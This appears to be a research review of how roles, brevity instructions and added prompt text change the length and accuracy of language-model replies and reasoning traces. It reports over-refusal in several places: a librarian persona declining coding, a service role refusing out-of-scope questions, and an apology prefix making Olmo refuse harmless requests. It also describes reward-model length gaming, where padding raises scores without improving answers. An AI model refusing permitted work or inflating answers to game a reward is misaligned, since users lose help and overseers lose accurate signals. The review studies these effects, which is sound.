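
The role cuts length by 10% without the limit (from 150 to 135 tokens) and by 12% with it (from 75 to 66). The limit cuts length by about half under either prompt. In this example, the role has a small effect of its own that hardly depends on the limit. If the service role had also produced 150 tokens without a limit, the request for brevity would have caused the whole reduction.

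The same design works for hints inside a biography, such as the minimalist engineer's sentences about his short code.

### The model acts out the character's limits

A character may also write less because it wouldn't know the answer or wouldn't consider the question its job. This happened with the librarian persona on Claude Opus 4.8 but not on GPT-5.5. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* suggests that Opus might have had more role-play training or might give persona text more weight relative to its usual tendency to help, but the experiment couldn't distinguish between the two.

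Support agents can't handle every request. They can't always see an account, they pass difficult cases to a supervisor, and a mug shop's agent doesn't normally calculate loan interest. A model playing one might reply to the loan question with "I can only help with orders", which is short and contains no working. If this explanation is right, replies to the mug refund question should change little, because refunds are part of the job. A few replies should be very short while many stay at normal length, whereas a change of style would shorten most replies somewhat.

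Apologies may be a particular risk because they can lead a model to refuse. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues started Olmo's replies with "I'm sorry", the model refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones, including a question about stopping a Python process. Human support agents often apologise, usually before helping. Nobody appears to have tested whether an apology at the start of a service bot's reply makes a trained chat model more likely to decline.

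Counting disclaimers, refusals and handovers is a useful start, but excluding those replies can distort the comparison. It is better to add a sentence such as "You can answer questions on any subject, including mathematics" to the prompt and run every question again. If answers become longer again mainly on questions outside the agent's job, the model was treating the role as a limit on what it should answer.

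### Any added text shortens the reply

One explanation is that models write less after a longer input, whatever it contains. In the length-prediction experiments by Wang and colleagues, a fixed system prompt usually shortened programming answers, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt's content from the effect of having a prompt at all.

Repeating an input gives a cleaner comparison, since it adds length but no new content. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) tested this on nine models that accept images. Giving the image and question twice shortened the output of seven, mostly by small amounts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average fell from 642 characters to 570, or 11%, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B's fell only from 1,176 to 1,166. Repeating the image may have caused some of this. When the researchers repeated only the question, which is more like lengthening a prompt, three models wrote slightly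 more and four slightly less.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) used the same kind of control for system prompts. The researchers pasted the default prompt in twice, raising the average input from 228 tokens to 452. Qwen3-4B's score on a test of using software tools moved from 22.9 to 23.6, well within the variation between runs. A prompt of almost the same length with new instructions raised the score to 37.5. The experiment measured success, not output length, but a developer could test length the same way by giving the model the service prompt once and then twice.

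This explanation doesn't hold in general, because many added roles lengthen replies, as the detailed expert roles tested by Xiao and colleagues did. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, personas lengthened answers most in the Qwen family. Among biographies of about equal length, some also lengthened Opus's output while others shortened it. Extra text doesn't reliably shorten replies even when it is part of the reply itself. Wang, Dravid and colleagues started Olmo's replies with ten openings that included randomly chosen tokens, and all ten produced longer replies on average.

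A small effect could still exist alongside the others, especially in reasoning models, and the neutral prompt would detect it.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies. "Outside the job" refers to questions the character wouldn't normally handle.

| Comparison | Kind of text | Request for brevity | Character's limits | Any added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
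| Neutral text instead of no prompt | No change | No change | No change | Shorter |
| Service role without brevity words instead of neutral text of equal length | Shorter | No change | Shorter outside the job | No change |
| Chat agent instead of email agent | Shorter | No change | No change | No change |
| Brevity words deleted from the role | No change | Longer | No change | Hardly any change |
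| Permission to answer anything added to the role | No change | No change | Longer outside the job | Hardly any change |

### Whether assistants are brief to begin with

The available evidence suggests that the plain sentence "You are a helpful assistant" does not shorten replies. This is evidence against a further assumption behind the original suspicion, that an assistant is naturally brief.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the difference between the user and assistant roles in a model's activations. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other, which removed much of what was specific to the topic because both reflections were about the same conversation. The average difference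 was a direction with the user at one end and the assistant at the other.

They then pushed the activations along this direction while the model wrote requests for 100 tasks, such as assembling flat-pack furniture. Another model rated how brief each request was, from 1 to 5 (most brief). The average rating was 1.66 without a push, 3.52 with a push towards the user and 1.01 with an equal push towards the assistant. For the furniture task, the model wrote a greeting and a plain request for help when pushed towards the user, and three long sentences about checking the parts, aligning the joints and tightening the fasteners when pushed towards the assistant.

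The direction was also somewhat related to brevity when the researchers did not alter the activations. Requests whose activations lay closer to the user end tended to get higher brevity scores, with a rank correlation of .322. On this scale, 0 means no relation and 1 means that both measures put the requests in the same order. With 100 requests, the 95% interval runs from roughly .13 to .49, so the relation is probably real but not strong. The brevity scores reflect a judge's impression of terseness, and the direction was only weakly related to the number of tokens.

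All of this text consisted of requests a user might send, not answers to problems. Strong pushes towards the user also made the model copy more of the task description, which accounts for some of the short, plain style. Still, moving towards the assistant side of the model made the text longer, so it is hard to argue that this side favours short text. Most of the twenty assistant-like traits that Jeong and colleagues examined, such as being helpful or explanatory, also pointed away from the user end. *The Assistant Axis* offers a reason why a particular kind of assistant might differ. The default persona appears to draw on several character archetypes, which could include both a brisk shop assistant and a patient tutor.

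*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measured excess length in actual answers with a new test called YapBench. Its 304 prompts each need only a very short answer. Some are almost empty messages that call for a clarifying question, some ask for a single fact, and some ask for one line of code. The researchers wrote the shortest adequate answer to each prompt and counted how many more characters a model used. They took the median excess for each type of prompt and averaged the three medians.

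The test covered 76 chat models without a system prompt, so each model acted as its default assistant. The briefest was GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, with medians of 18, 36 and 14 extra characters, which average 22.7. GPT-5.2 averaged 86.8, still among the ten best scores. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave just the name, while several newer models added Jupiter's diameter and other facts.

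Default assistants therefore tend to write too much when a short answer would do. YapBench can't show whether they write too little when a problem needs step-by-step working, because it contains no such problems and gives any reply shorter than the reference answer a score of zero. But its results make it unlikely that assistants leave out steps because they generally prefer brevity.

### Why training can reward length

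Borisov and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They didn't compare models before and after that stage, so this is an interpretation. It fits their finding that newer and more capable models weren't reliably briefer. Across 57 models, the correlation between release date and excess length was 0.21, so release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

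A common form of post-training uses preferences. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer then trains a reward model to give each answer a score *R* that predicts these choices, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

The assistant then learns to write answers that get high scores. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough. The formula then scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The assistant can therefore raise its score by adding words, without improving the answer. A shorter answer gets the same score as a longer one only if it is enough better that raters would choose it 60% of the time if both were the same length.

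The studies that Borisov and colleagues review suggest that this happens in practice. Shen and colleagues (2023) found that reward models can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text doesn't help. Other researchers found that GPT-4, acting as a judge, favoured longer answers over shorter ones of similar quality. Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models questions whose answers were already in the text, so the models didn't need to calculate anything. Models that had gone through preference training often calculated anyway and sometimes introduced mistakes. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer even when it was wrong and the shorter one was right.

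Developers can correct for this. Dubois and colleagues (2024) devised a way to remove the effect of length when comparing models' answers, and a developer could also reward concise replies directly. Preference training explains why many assistants have been wordy, but newer ones may not be. OpenAI, for example, says that GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise than its predecessors.

### Which explanation fits which role

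None of the four explanations gives a good reason to expect the bare sentence "You are a helpful assistant" to make a chat model's replies much shorter. The model already acts as an assistant, and the sentence contains no request for brevity, implies no relevant limit, and adds only a few tokens. If replies get much shorter, the developer should check the rest of the prompt before concluding that this sentence is the cause.

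In the minimalist engineer role, the models were probably following the hints about length in his biography, but they may also have been imitating how such an engineer would write. Imitation explains the calculator role better, because calculators produce bare answers, though a model could equally take the role as an implied instruction about format.

The librarian role is the clearest case of a model acting out a limit, but only on Opus. The first explanation is also consistent with expert roles lengthening answers, since expert advice is often long and cautious.

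The effect of a customer-service role without brevity words is still uncertain. The experiments on openings show that a cue can call up a style and a length, and that its influence can last for hundreds of tokens. They don't show that service agents in the training data write briefly or that this association survives post-training. The role could also shorten some replies by making the model decline questions outside its job. Preference training and the usual greetings and apologies push towards longer replies. The comparison between a chat agent and an email agent would test whether the role calls up a short style, and adding a sentence that permits the model to answer anything would test whether declined questions shorten the replies. Both tests need only small changes to the prompt, and a program can measure the results without anyone marking the answers.

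## Measuring what brevity costs when the working is in the reply

Some models write no reasoning trace, and developers can switch the trace off in others, such as GPT-5.2. Without a trace, the visible reply has to contain all the working, so a prompt that shortens it may remove steps the model needs. Nearly all the experiments on this use a brevity instruction instead of a role, so they show how much accuracy a shorter reply loses but not whether a role shortens replies.

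A developer who asks for brevity may want concise working, a one-sentence explanation or the answer alone, and models don't reliably distinguish these. In *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs*, Tang, Ou and colleagues (2025) gave two open models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic word problems followed by one of about fifty short requests. The problems came from GSM8K, with new numbers and settings so that the models couldn't rely on remembered answers.

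| Request after the problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| "A simple answer will do." | 93% | 95% |
| "Please respond as concisely as you can." | 68% | 93% |
| "Answer in one sentence." | 40% | 70% |
| "Please only provide the final answer." | 38% | 46% |

Qwen scored almost the same when asked for one sentence as when asked for the answer alone, so it probably used the sentence to state the answer instead of working it out. Llama kept more of its accuracy, partly because it sometimes wrote out the steps despite the instruction to be brief. A high score can mean that the model did not follow the brevity instruction, so accuracy is hard to interpret unless the experimenter also records length.

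### Working in fewer words

Unlike those requests, the concise step-by-step prompt that Renze and Guven tested includes an instruction to keep the working. It halved the length of replies, and accuracy clearly fell only for GPT-3.5 on mathematics. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of ten sets. All their prompts began "You are an intelligent assistant", so the role can't explain any difference between their results.

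Only two of the ten sets were mathematics. GPT-3.5's results on the other eight hardly changed, so its average over all ten fell by just 2.95%, which was not statistically significant. A support bot's average score could similarly miss a loss on refund questions if most of the test questions are about opening hours. GPT-4's result is also less reassuring than it looks, because it answered at least half the questions correctly on every run, which left little room to detect small differences.

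A word limit can raise accuracy. *Concise Thoughts* (Nayab, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA2-70B on three sets of arithmetic word problems, asking it to reason step by step with and without a limit. A 30-word limit raised average accuracy by 4.41 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 5 and 7 points on the two simpler sets, and by about 1 point on the third, GSM8K.

LLaMA2's accuracy on GSM8K depended on the size of the word limit. It scored 36.0% with no limit, 31.8% with a 15-word limit and 41.8% with a 100-word limit. Falcon-40B scored 31.5% with no limit and between 27.1% and 28.2% at every limit tested. Nayab and colleagues suggest that a model of Falcon's size can't easily handle harder problems and a word limit together.

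LLaMA2 also overshot its limits. When asked to stay within 30 words, it solved 37.1% of the GSM8K problems, but it solved only 10.8% of all the problems in 40 words or fewer. The experiment therefore measured the effect of asking for 30 words, which is smaller than the effect of keeping to 30 words would have been.

*Concise Thoughts* used models that are now very old. *Sketch-of-Thought* (2025) compared full working with two requests for shorter working and averaged the results over all its models. Full working took 228 tokens and scored 79.1%. Limiting the whole chain to 45 words cut this to 72 tokens, and limiting each step to five words cut it to 55. Both limits scored 74.4%, so removing about 70% to 75% of the tokens lowered the score by just under 5 points.

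In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tested a wider range of requests on several models. Their 31 prompts included requests to write only in bullet points, leave out spaces and answer in Chinese. The table gives accuracy and average token count for some of these prompts on 500 mathematics problems from MMLU-Pro.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
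|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 81%, 586 tokens | 81%, 324 tokens | 74%, 552 tokens |
| Be concise | 80%, 415 tokens | 78%, 227 tokens | 77%, 443 tokens |
| Don't use proper grammar | 79%, 189 tokens | 77%, 173 tokens | 68%, 217 tokens |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79%, 222 tokens | 77%, 130 tokens | 63%, 304 tokens |
| Give only the final answer | 42%, 10 tokens | 48%, 8 tokens | 43%, 20 tokens |

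GPT-4o's accuracy fell two points when it wrote its working without grammar and used two-thirds fewer tokens, but 39 points when it left out the working. Much of an ordinary step-by-step answer is evidently connecting prose that the model doesn't need. Unusual formats reduced Llama's accuracy more. Llama scored 63% with 304 tokens of numbers and 70% with 194 tokens of bullet points, so length alone doesn't determine accuracy.

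### Small models respond unevenly

A developer who wants to save money may also choose a small model, and small models vary widely in how they respond to brevity instructions. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared several instructions on five small models, using GSM8K, and the table shows three of those models. Qwen2.5-Math was trained specially for mathematics. In the last row, the model first estimated how many tokens it needed and then had to use fewer.

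| Instruction | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 77.3%, 220 tokens | 84.4%, 301 tokens | 82.8%, 306 tokens |
| Be concise | 78.2%, 168 tokens | 83.8%, 258 tokens | 82.9%, 304 tokens |
| At most 100 words | 71.7%, 130 tokens | 63.8%, 69 tokens | 81.7%, 298 tokens |
| Model sets its own limit | 73.2%, 244 tokens | 22.2%, 30 tokens | 80.2%, 610 tokens |

With the 100-word limit, Qwen2.5-3B wrote about half of what the limit allowed, and its accuracy fell by 20 points. The mathematics model wrote almost as much as before, and its accuracy fell by one point. When the models set their own limits, Qwen2.5-3B nearly stopped showing its working, while the mathematics model doubled its output. A developer who tested the 100-word limit on one of these models would learn very little about its effect on the other.

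Worked examples shortened the models' working more reliably than instructions did. Showing a model eight short solutions before the question had this effect in every model family the researchers tested. They then trained each model on its own shortest correct solutions, some of which were generated using such examples. This cut output by about 30% on average and kept accuracy roughly the same. The models could evidently reason in fewer words, but they didn't always do so when simply asked.

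### When the prompt demands only the answer

Leaving out the working reduces accuracy more on problems with more steps. Given the request "Please only provide the final answer", the models that Tang and colleagues tested solved around 70% of the two-step problems, but accuracy was over 40% lower on problems with three or more steps. To stop Llama from including some working, the researchers started each reply themselves with "The answer is". Both models then solved fewer than one in ten of the six-step problems. Without any request for brevity, the number of steps affected accuracy much less.

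Many of the answers that remained correct may have been lucky. The researchers turned the problems into multiple-choice questions and showed each one with its four options in all 24 possible orders. Llama gave the same answer in at least half of the orders for about 80% of the problems, but in all 24 for only about 20%. Both models also chose option B too often, although calculating the answer should not favor any letter.

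Tang and colleagues tried two remedies. One is a system prompt for when the user poses a logical problem and wants a simple reply. It tells the model to apologise, explain that a simple reply can't give a correct answer, and then work through the problem step by step.

The other remedy is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Qwen wrote eight replies to each training problem under the system prompt above. It then judged these replies and kept only those that included an apology, showed the working before the answer and had no contradictions. The researchers trained both models on 6,400 of these replies and 1,600 ordinary solutions, without the system prompt, so that the models would learn to show their working unprompted.

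The table gives Qwen's accuracy. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and here it includes only the multiple-choice ones.

| Test | No request | Answer only | Answer only, with system prompt | Answer only, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.5% | 41.7% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| MATH | 81.3% | 39.4% | 78.2% | 77.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 85.8% | 67.2% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
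| MMLU, science and mathematics | 88.7% | 79.9% | 85.9% | 88.5% |

A model can guess a multiple-choice answer, and many MMLU questions test recall, so the smaller losses on the last two tests don't mean that working matters less to reasoning there. Llama's losses were similar to Qwen's, but the system prompt helped Llama less. On BIG-Bench Hard, Llama's score fell from 86.8% to 64.6%, recovered to 75.0% with the system prompt and reached 87.9% after fine-tuning.

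Putting "Let's think step by step" in the system prompt raised Qwen's GSM8K score only from 41.7% to 42.5%, because the model still followed the user's later request for just the answer. The system prompt that worked mentions that request and includes instructions for handling it.

Accuracy was harder to restore in smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.8% to 6.4%, and the two remedies raised it to 58.8% and 72.4%. On BIG-Bench Hard, neither remedy recovered much of the model's loss.

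Both remedies restore accuracy by making the reply longer. Tang and colleagues assume that a person who asks a reasoning question wants a correct answer more than a brief one. That is sensible for a refund, but the customer also gets an apology and several lines of arithmetic. If the developer's own prompt contains the instruction to give only the answer, deleting that instruction is simpler than adding a second one to override it.

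### Token complexity

Lee and colleagues propose a simple rule behind results like these. Each question has a minimum number of tokens for a given model, which they call its token complexity. The model answers correctly if its reply is at least that long and fails if it is shorter. Let *X* be a reply to question *i*, *t(X)* its length in tokens and *τᵢ* the token complexity. If *aᵢ(X)* is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, the rule is

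aᵢ(X) = 1 if t(X) ≥ τᵢ, and aᵢ(X) = 0 if t(X) < τᵢ.

To estimate *τᵢ*, the researchers asked the same question with all 31 prompts and looked for the length that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Suppose six prompts produce these replies to a loan question:

| Tokens | 8 | 30 | 55 | 90 | 140 | 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |

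A threshold of 55 tokens matches five of the six results, and no other threshold does better, so the estimate is 55. The 140-token reply is an exception, perhaps because the model made an arithmetic error. For one real question from MATH-500, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, with two exceptions among the 31 prompts.

The rule explains why one word limit for every question wastes tokens. Suppose five questions have token complexities of 5, 40, 60 and 150, with the last question beyond the model at any length. If every reply has 100 tokens, the model solves three questions. If each solvable question gets exactly what it needs and the impossible one gets nothing, the model solves four, with an average of

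(5 + 40 + 60 + 150 + 0) / 5 = 51 tokens.

Lee and colleagues used the same calculation to estimate how short replies could be without losing accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-4o averaged 266 tokens with step-by-step working and 190 when they asked it to be concise, but the theoretical minimum was 24. No prompt is likely to get near that figure, since the model would have to predict each question's threshold before answering.

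Models do adjust their length to some extent. GPT-4o wrote more on problems that it couldn't solve without working, even under prompts with a word limit. But tight limits weakened this adjustment. The rank correlation between reply length and token complexity was 0.54 when the prompt asked for no proper grammar, but only 0.28 with a ten-word limit. A strict limit therefore hurts accuracy especially on hard questions, because the model has less room to write the extra working they need.

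Across models and tests, the thresholds correctly classified between 90% and 97% of replies as right or wrong. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same replies they then classified. Also, if a model solves a question under all 31 prompts, or under none, a suitable threshold classifies every reply to that question correctly even though length made no difference.

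The threshold also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same accuracy on GSM8K, but their average token complexities were 42.4 and 17.9. A word limit that is safe for one model may be too tight for a weaker one. All of these estimates come from mathematics, so they may not apply to other kinds of questions.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, on tasks including searching a list for a matching pair and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Step-by-step working greatly improved accuracy on both, and its length grew roughly in proportion to the input. For inputs of size 101, limits of 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the improvement, while 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy. With any fixed limit, accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, as expected from the theory of written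 steps. A limit tested on short orders may therefore fail on long ones.

### The 26-point gain from brevity

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) seems to contradict most of this. It reports that large models gained about 26 percentage points when the prompt told them to be brief. Hakim first ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five public tests. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, small models did better on average than large ones. Small models here have up to 10 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training, and large ones have at least 70 billion.

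Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models under three prompts.

| Prompt | Large models | Small models | Gap | Median length, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 84.4% | 44.2 points | 197 tokens |
| Brief | 66.5% | 81.3% | 14.8 points | 78 tokens |
| Answer only | 61.7% | 69.5% | 7.8 points | 57 tokens |

The paper also gives the gap under ordinary prompts as 28.4 points. That figure is an average over all the small and large models in the first experiment, whereas 44.2 comes from the seven models in the second. Hakim chose the four large models partly because they seemed especially prone to overlong answers, and therefore treats the two-thirds reduction in the gap as an upper bound. Two of the four, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are below the study's cut-off for a large model.

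The choice of problems is a more serious difficulty. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to look more ordinary when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean. Hakim's models always picked the most likely next token, so repeating the same prompt should give the same answer. But changing the wording can change which problems a model solves, even if the new wording is no better.

Suppose a large model always solves 700 of 1,000 problems, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 200 with half of all possible prompt wordings. The first prompt solves 800. Its 200 failures are the 100 impossible problems and 100 that it missed because of its wording. A new prompt of equal quality solves about 50 of these failures, so accuracy on them rises from 0% to 25%. But it also fails on about 50 problems that the first prompt solved, so its total is still 800. Retesting only the failures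 would therefore show a 25-point gain even though overall accuracy hadn't changed.

Regression to the mean could also explain the paper's most striking result, that the large models overtook the small ones on the selected GSM8K and MMLU problems. Large models did better than small ones on 715 of the 1,485 problems and worse on only 115, so a return to their usual performance would put them ahead.

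Hakim could have checked for this by trying a neutral rewording on the 115 problems and the brief prompt on the other 1,370. Even if the whole gain is real, it amounts to about 30 problems (26.3% of 115), or 2% of the full collection. A loss of 2.2 percentage points on the remaining problems would cancel it.

The prompts also differed in more than length. For the multiple-choice questions, which make up 68 of the 115 problems, the ordinary prompt contained only the question and "Answer". The brief prompt said that the question was multiple-choice and asked for a letter. The scoring program marked a reply wrong if it couldn't find a letter, so a large model that explained the right option without naming its letter would fail under the ordinary prompt and pass under the brief one. Hakim checked 200 random replies and found that the program had read 98.5% correctly. But the few misread replies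 could be concentrated in the 7.7% of problems where large models appeared to fail.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the ordinary prompt asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the brief one allowed ten words and asked for a reason. The gap there grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that these questions need elaboration, but the brief prompt allowed more of it than the ordinary one.

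The comparison between the brief and answer-only prompts is more relevant to the effect of written working. Large models scored 66.5% with the brief prompt and 61.7% with the answer-only prompt, and Hakim concludes that some reasoning helps. Tang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found differences in the same direction, but much larger ones. The gap between large and small models was smaller under the answer-only prompt, but this was not an improvement, because small models lost nearly 12 points and large ones lost about 5.

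However, these two prompts don't cleanly separate replies with working from replies without it. The large models' median was 57 tokens, and a letter or a number takes only a few, so they often wrote more than the answer. The brief multiple-choice prompt also asked for the letter first and then one sentence of explanation. If the model followed that order, the explanation came too late to improve its choice.

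Long working may still cause some errors, as the gains that Nayab and colleagues found with LLaMA2 suggest. Hakim's best evidence for this comes from 13 selected GSM8K problems, where the brief prompt asked for the essential calculation steps in under 50 words. The other studies also found this kind of concise working to be fairly safe. Hakim's evidence does not support asking for the answer alone.

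### Too little room to correct the question

A short reply can also be wrong when the question needs no calculation. If a customer asks how to claim on a lifetime guarantee that the shop has never offered, the model needs information about the shop's guarantees and has to correct the customer. A prompt that asks for brevity may make that correction less likely.

Giskard, a company that sells testing tools for AI systems, found such an effect in its own benchmark, Phare. Its report, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), describes questions built on false premises, including one about a nonexistent agreement between France and Italy, for which one model invented details. Instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the models less reliable, and in the worst case cut resistance to such inventions by 20%.

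In *Phare*, Giskard's technical paper, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) compared several neutral system prompts with several concise ones, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single wording. They tested 17 models with questions in English, French and Spanish, some drawn from satirical websites. Three other language models judged each answer by majority vote, against either the correct answer or an explanation of the satire. The concise prompts made a statistically significant difference for 11 of the 17 models.

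Dora's explanation is that a good rebuttal usually takes more words than a made-up answer, so a model asked to be brief has too little room for it. The comparison of prompts can't confirm this. "We don't offer a guarantee" is five words and would fit within almost any limit. The request for brevity may instead suggest that the question has a short factual answer, which the model then supplies. A developer could test this by adding "If the question contains a mistake, point it out" to the concise prompt. If the model then corrects more false premises in replies of the same length, lack of room was not the main cause.

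## Models that reason before they reply

A reasoning model writes its working in a trace before it starts the reply, so the reply's length doesn't show how much working it did. For the mug refund, the trace can contain all four lines of arithmetic while the customer sees only "$0". A prompt that cuts the explanation from that reply removes words the model would have written after it had the answer. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) prompted Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, to reply with only the final answer. On the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, the model still wrote a median of more than 3,600 tokens of reasoning first.

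The prompt could still lower accuracy, because the model reads it before writing the trace. A role meant to make the reply brisk might also make the model reason less. For the claim to hold for these models, the wording of the prompt has to shorten the trace, and the shorter trace has to lower accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested either effect with a customer-service role. The closest evidence comes from experiments with irrelevant text, requests for concise reasoning, and effort settings.

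### Shakespeare before the question

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested whether reasoning models work on a problem in the same way when the prompt also contains something else. They gave five models the questions from GPQA Diamond and 400 mathematics problems of olympiad difficulty. Each model received each problem in four ways:

- alone
- after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data
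- as the second turn of a conversation that began with a different problem
- together with a second problem, with both to be solved in one reply

In the last case, the researchers halved the length of the trace to get a figure per problem. The table shows selected results, with the figures for the problem alone to the left of each arrow.

| Model and test | Added to the prompt | Tokens in trace | Accuracy |
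|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | Shakespeare | 10,762 → 3,711 (−66%) | 78.3% → 57.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | Second problem | 10,762 → 7,466 (−31%) | 78.3% → 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA Diamond | Shakespeare | 12,927 → 10,922 (−16%) | 89.6% → 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA Diamond | Earlier turn | 12,927 → 3,334 (−74%) | 89.6% → 88.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, olympiad | Second problem | 23,090 → 13,653 (−41%) | 82.8% → 67.0% |
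| Kimi K2 Thinking, olympiad | Earlier turn | 29,615 → 30,421 (+3%) | 74.8% → 72.8% |

Reasoning traces got shorter in 29 of the 30 comparisons, all but the last row. Accuracy also fell in 29, though often by only a point or two, which could be chance on a test with 198 questions. Larger cuts in reasoning did not reliably come with larger losses in accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash's traces shrank by three-quarters after an earlier turn and its accuracy fell by about one point, while gpt-oss-120b's traces shrank by less than a third when it had a second problem to solve and its accuracy fell by 14 points.

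The added text shortened the traces even when it was on the subject. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and their proofs, the two models they tested wrote slightly shorter traces than they had with Shakespeare and scored about the same. On MATH-500, adding a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 18%, and longer additions shortened them by about half.

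This supports the idea that any added text shortens a model's output, at least when the output is a reasoning trace. Adding Shakespeare to the prompt shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 53%, but its replies by only 19% when the trace was switched off. It made the traces of Olmo 3's reasoning version 22% shorter, but made replies 26% longer in a version that doesn't write traces.

### Checking is the first thing to go

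A trace usually contains an answer long before it ends. On MATH-500 problems with nothing added to the prompt, Qwen3-32B first stated a candidate answer after about 800 tokens and then wrote another 2,600, many of them to check its work. With Shakespeare in the prompt, the model took 12% fewer tokens to reach the first candidate and wrote 36% fewer after it. Two other models showed the same pattern more strongly.

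Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the shorter traces had needed less checking, perhaps because the model happened to write cleaner solutions. They took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens and had Qwen3-32B rewrite them under different prompts. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so only the prompt could explain a difference. The model ended its reasoning within the 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before the problem. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, appeared in 11% of the new endings without the added text and in 5% with it.

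Qwen3-32B also gave higher confidence ratings to the same reasoning when the prompt contained a Shakespeare play. The researchers took traces written with the play in the prompt and inserted a request for a confidence rating near the end. The model chose the top rating for 85% of the traces when the play was present and 41% when it was absent. The effect on stopping varies by model. Gemma 4 31B ended its traces hardly more often with the added text, but up to twice as often after an earlier turn.

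Less checking does little harm when the model's first answer is right. For 30 of the olympiad problems, Rodionov and colleagues ran two models 50 times per problem and sorted the problems by how often the models solved them with nothing added. Adding Shakespeare lowered accuracy mostly on the medium and hard problems. On this evidence, a support bot with a shortened reasoning trace would probably still get the opening hours right, but it would be more likely to make a mistake on a refund that involves a discount, a voucher and two partial returns.

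But a shorter trace doesn't explain the whole loss. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the shortened olympiad traces and let the models continue.

| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| With Shakespeare | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Extra check, Shakespeare still in the prompt | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Extra check, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |

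The extra check helped both models more without the play, so the surrounding text made checking less effective as well as less frequent. Gemma recovered most of its loss, while Qwen recovered less than a quarter of its own.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a small Olmo model on examples with irrelevant text until such text hardly shortened its traces. Before the training, adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation to MATH-500 problems cut the trace by 40% and accuracy by 5.4 points. After the training, the model wrote 2,606 tokens per problem with the conversation and 2,869 without it, but the conversation still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 89.8%. Restoring the length did almost nothing for accuracy, so most of the loss in this model must have come from some other effect of the long conversation.

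### How far this applies to roles

Rodionov and colleagues did not test role prompts, so applying their results to roles is an inference. There is reason to expect a smaller effect from a role, because a 100-word description is about 130 tokens, while the main experiments added 64,000. In the test that rewrote the ends of traces, 128 tokens of Shakespeare raised the share of traces that stopped from 21% to only 26%. The plays were also obviously irrelevant, whereas the model is supposed to use a role as an instruction, and nobody knows whether this difference makes a role's effect on the trace larger or smaller.

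The rest of a support bot's prompt may matter more than the role. In real use, thousands of tokens of policies and product details often precede the question, and a difficult refund request usually comes after several turns about something else. Both conditions resemble those that shortened reasoning traces. When a developer blames the word "assistant" for a wrong refund decision, the cause could easily be the returns policy in the prompt or the earlier conversation.

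Asking the models to think more didn't undo the effect. Rodionov and colleagues tried several such prompts and reported the best, a demand for maximum effort "with no shortcuts permitted". With Shakespeare present, gpt-oss-120b wrote 14% more reasoning than under the standard prompt, but its olympiad score fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. Gemma gained about four points and Qwen about three, although Qwen wrote slightly less reasoning.

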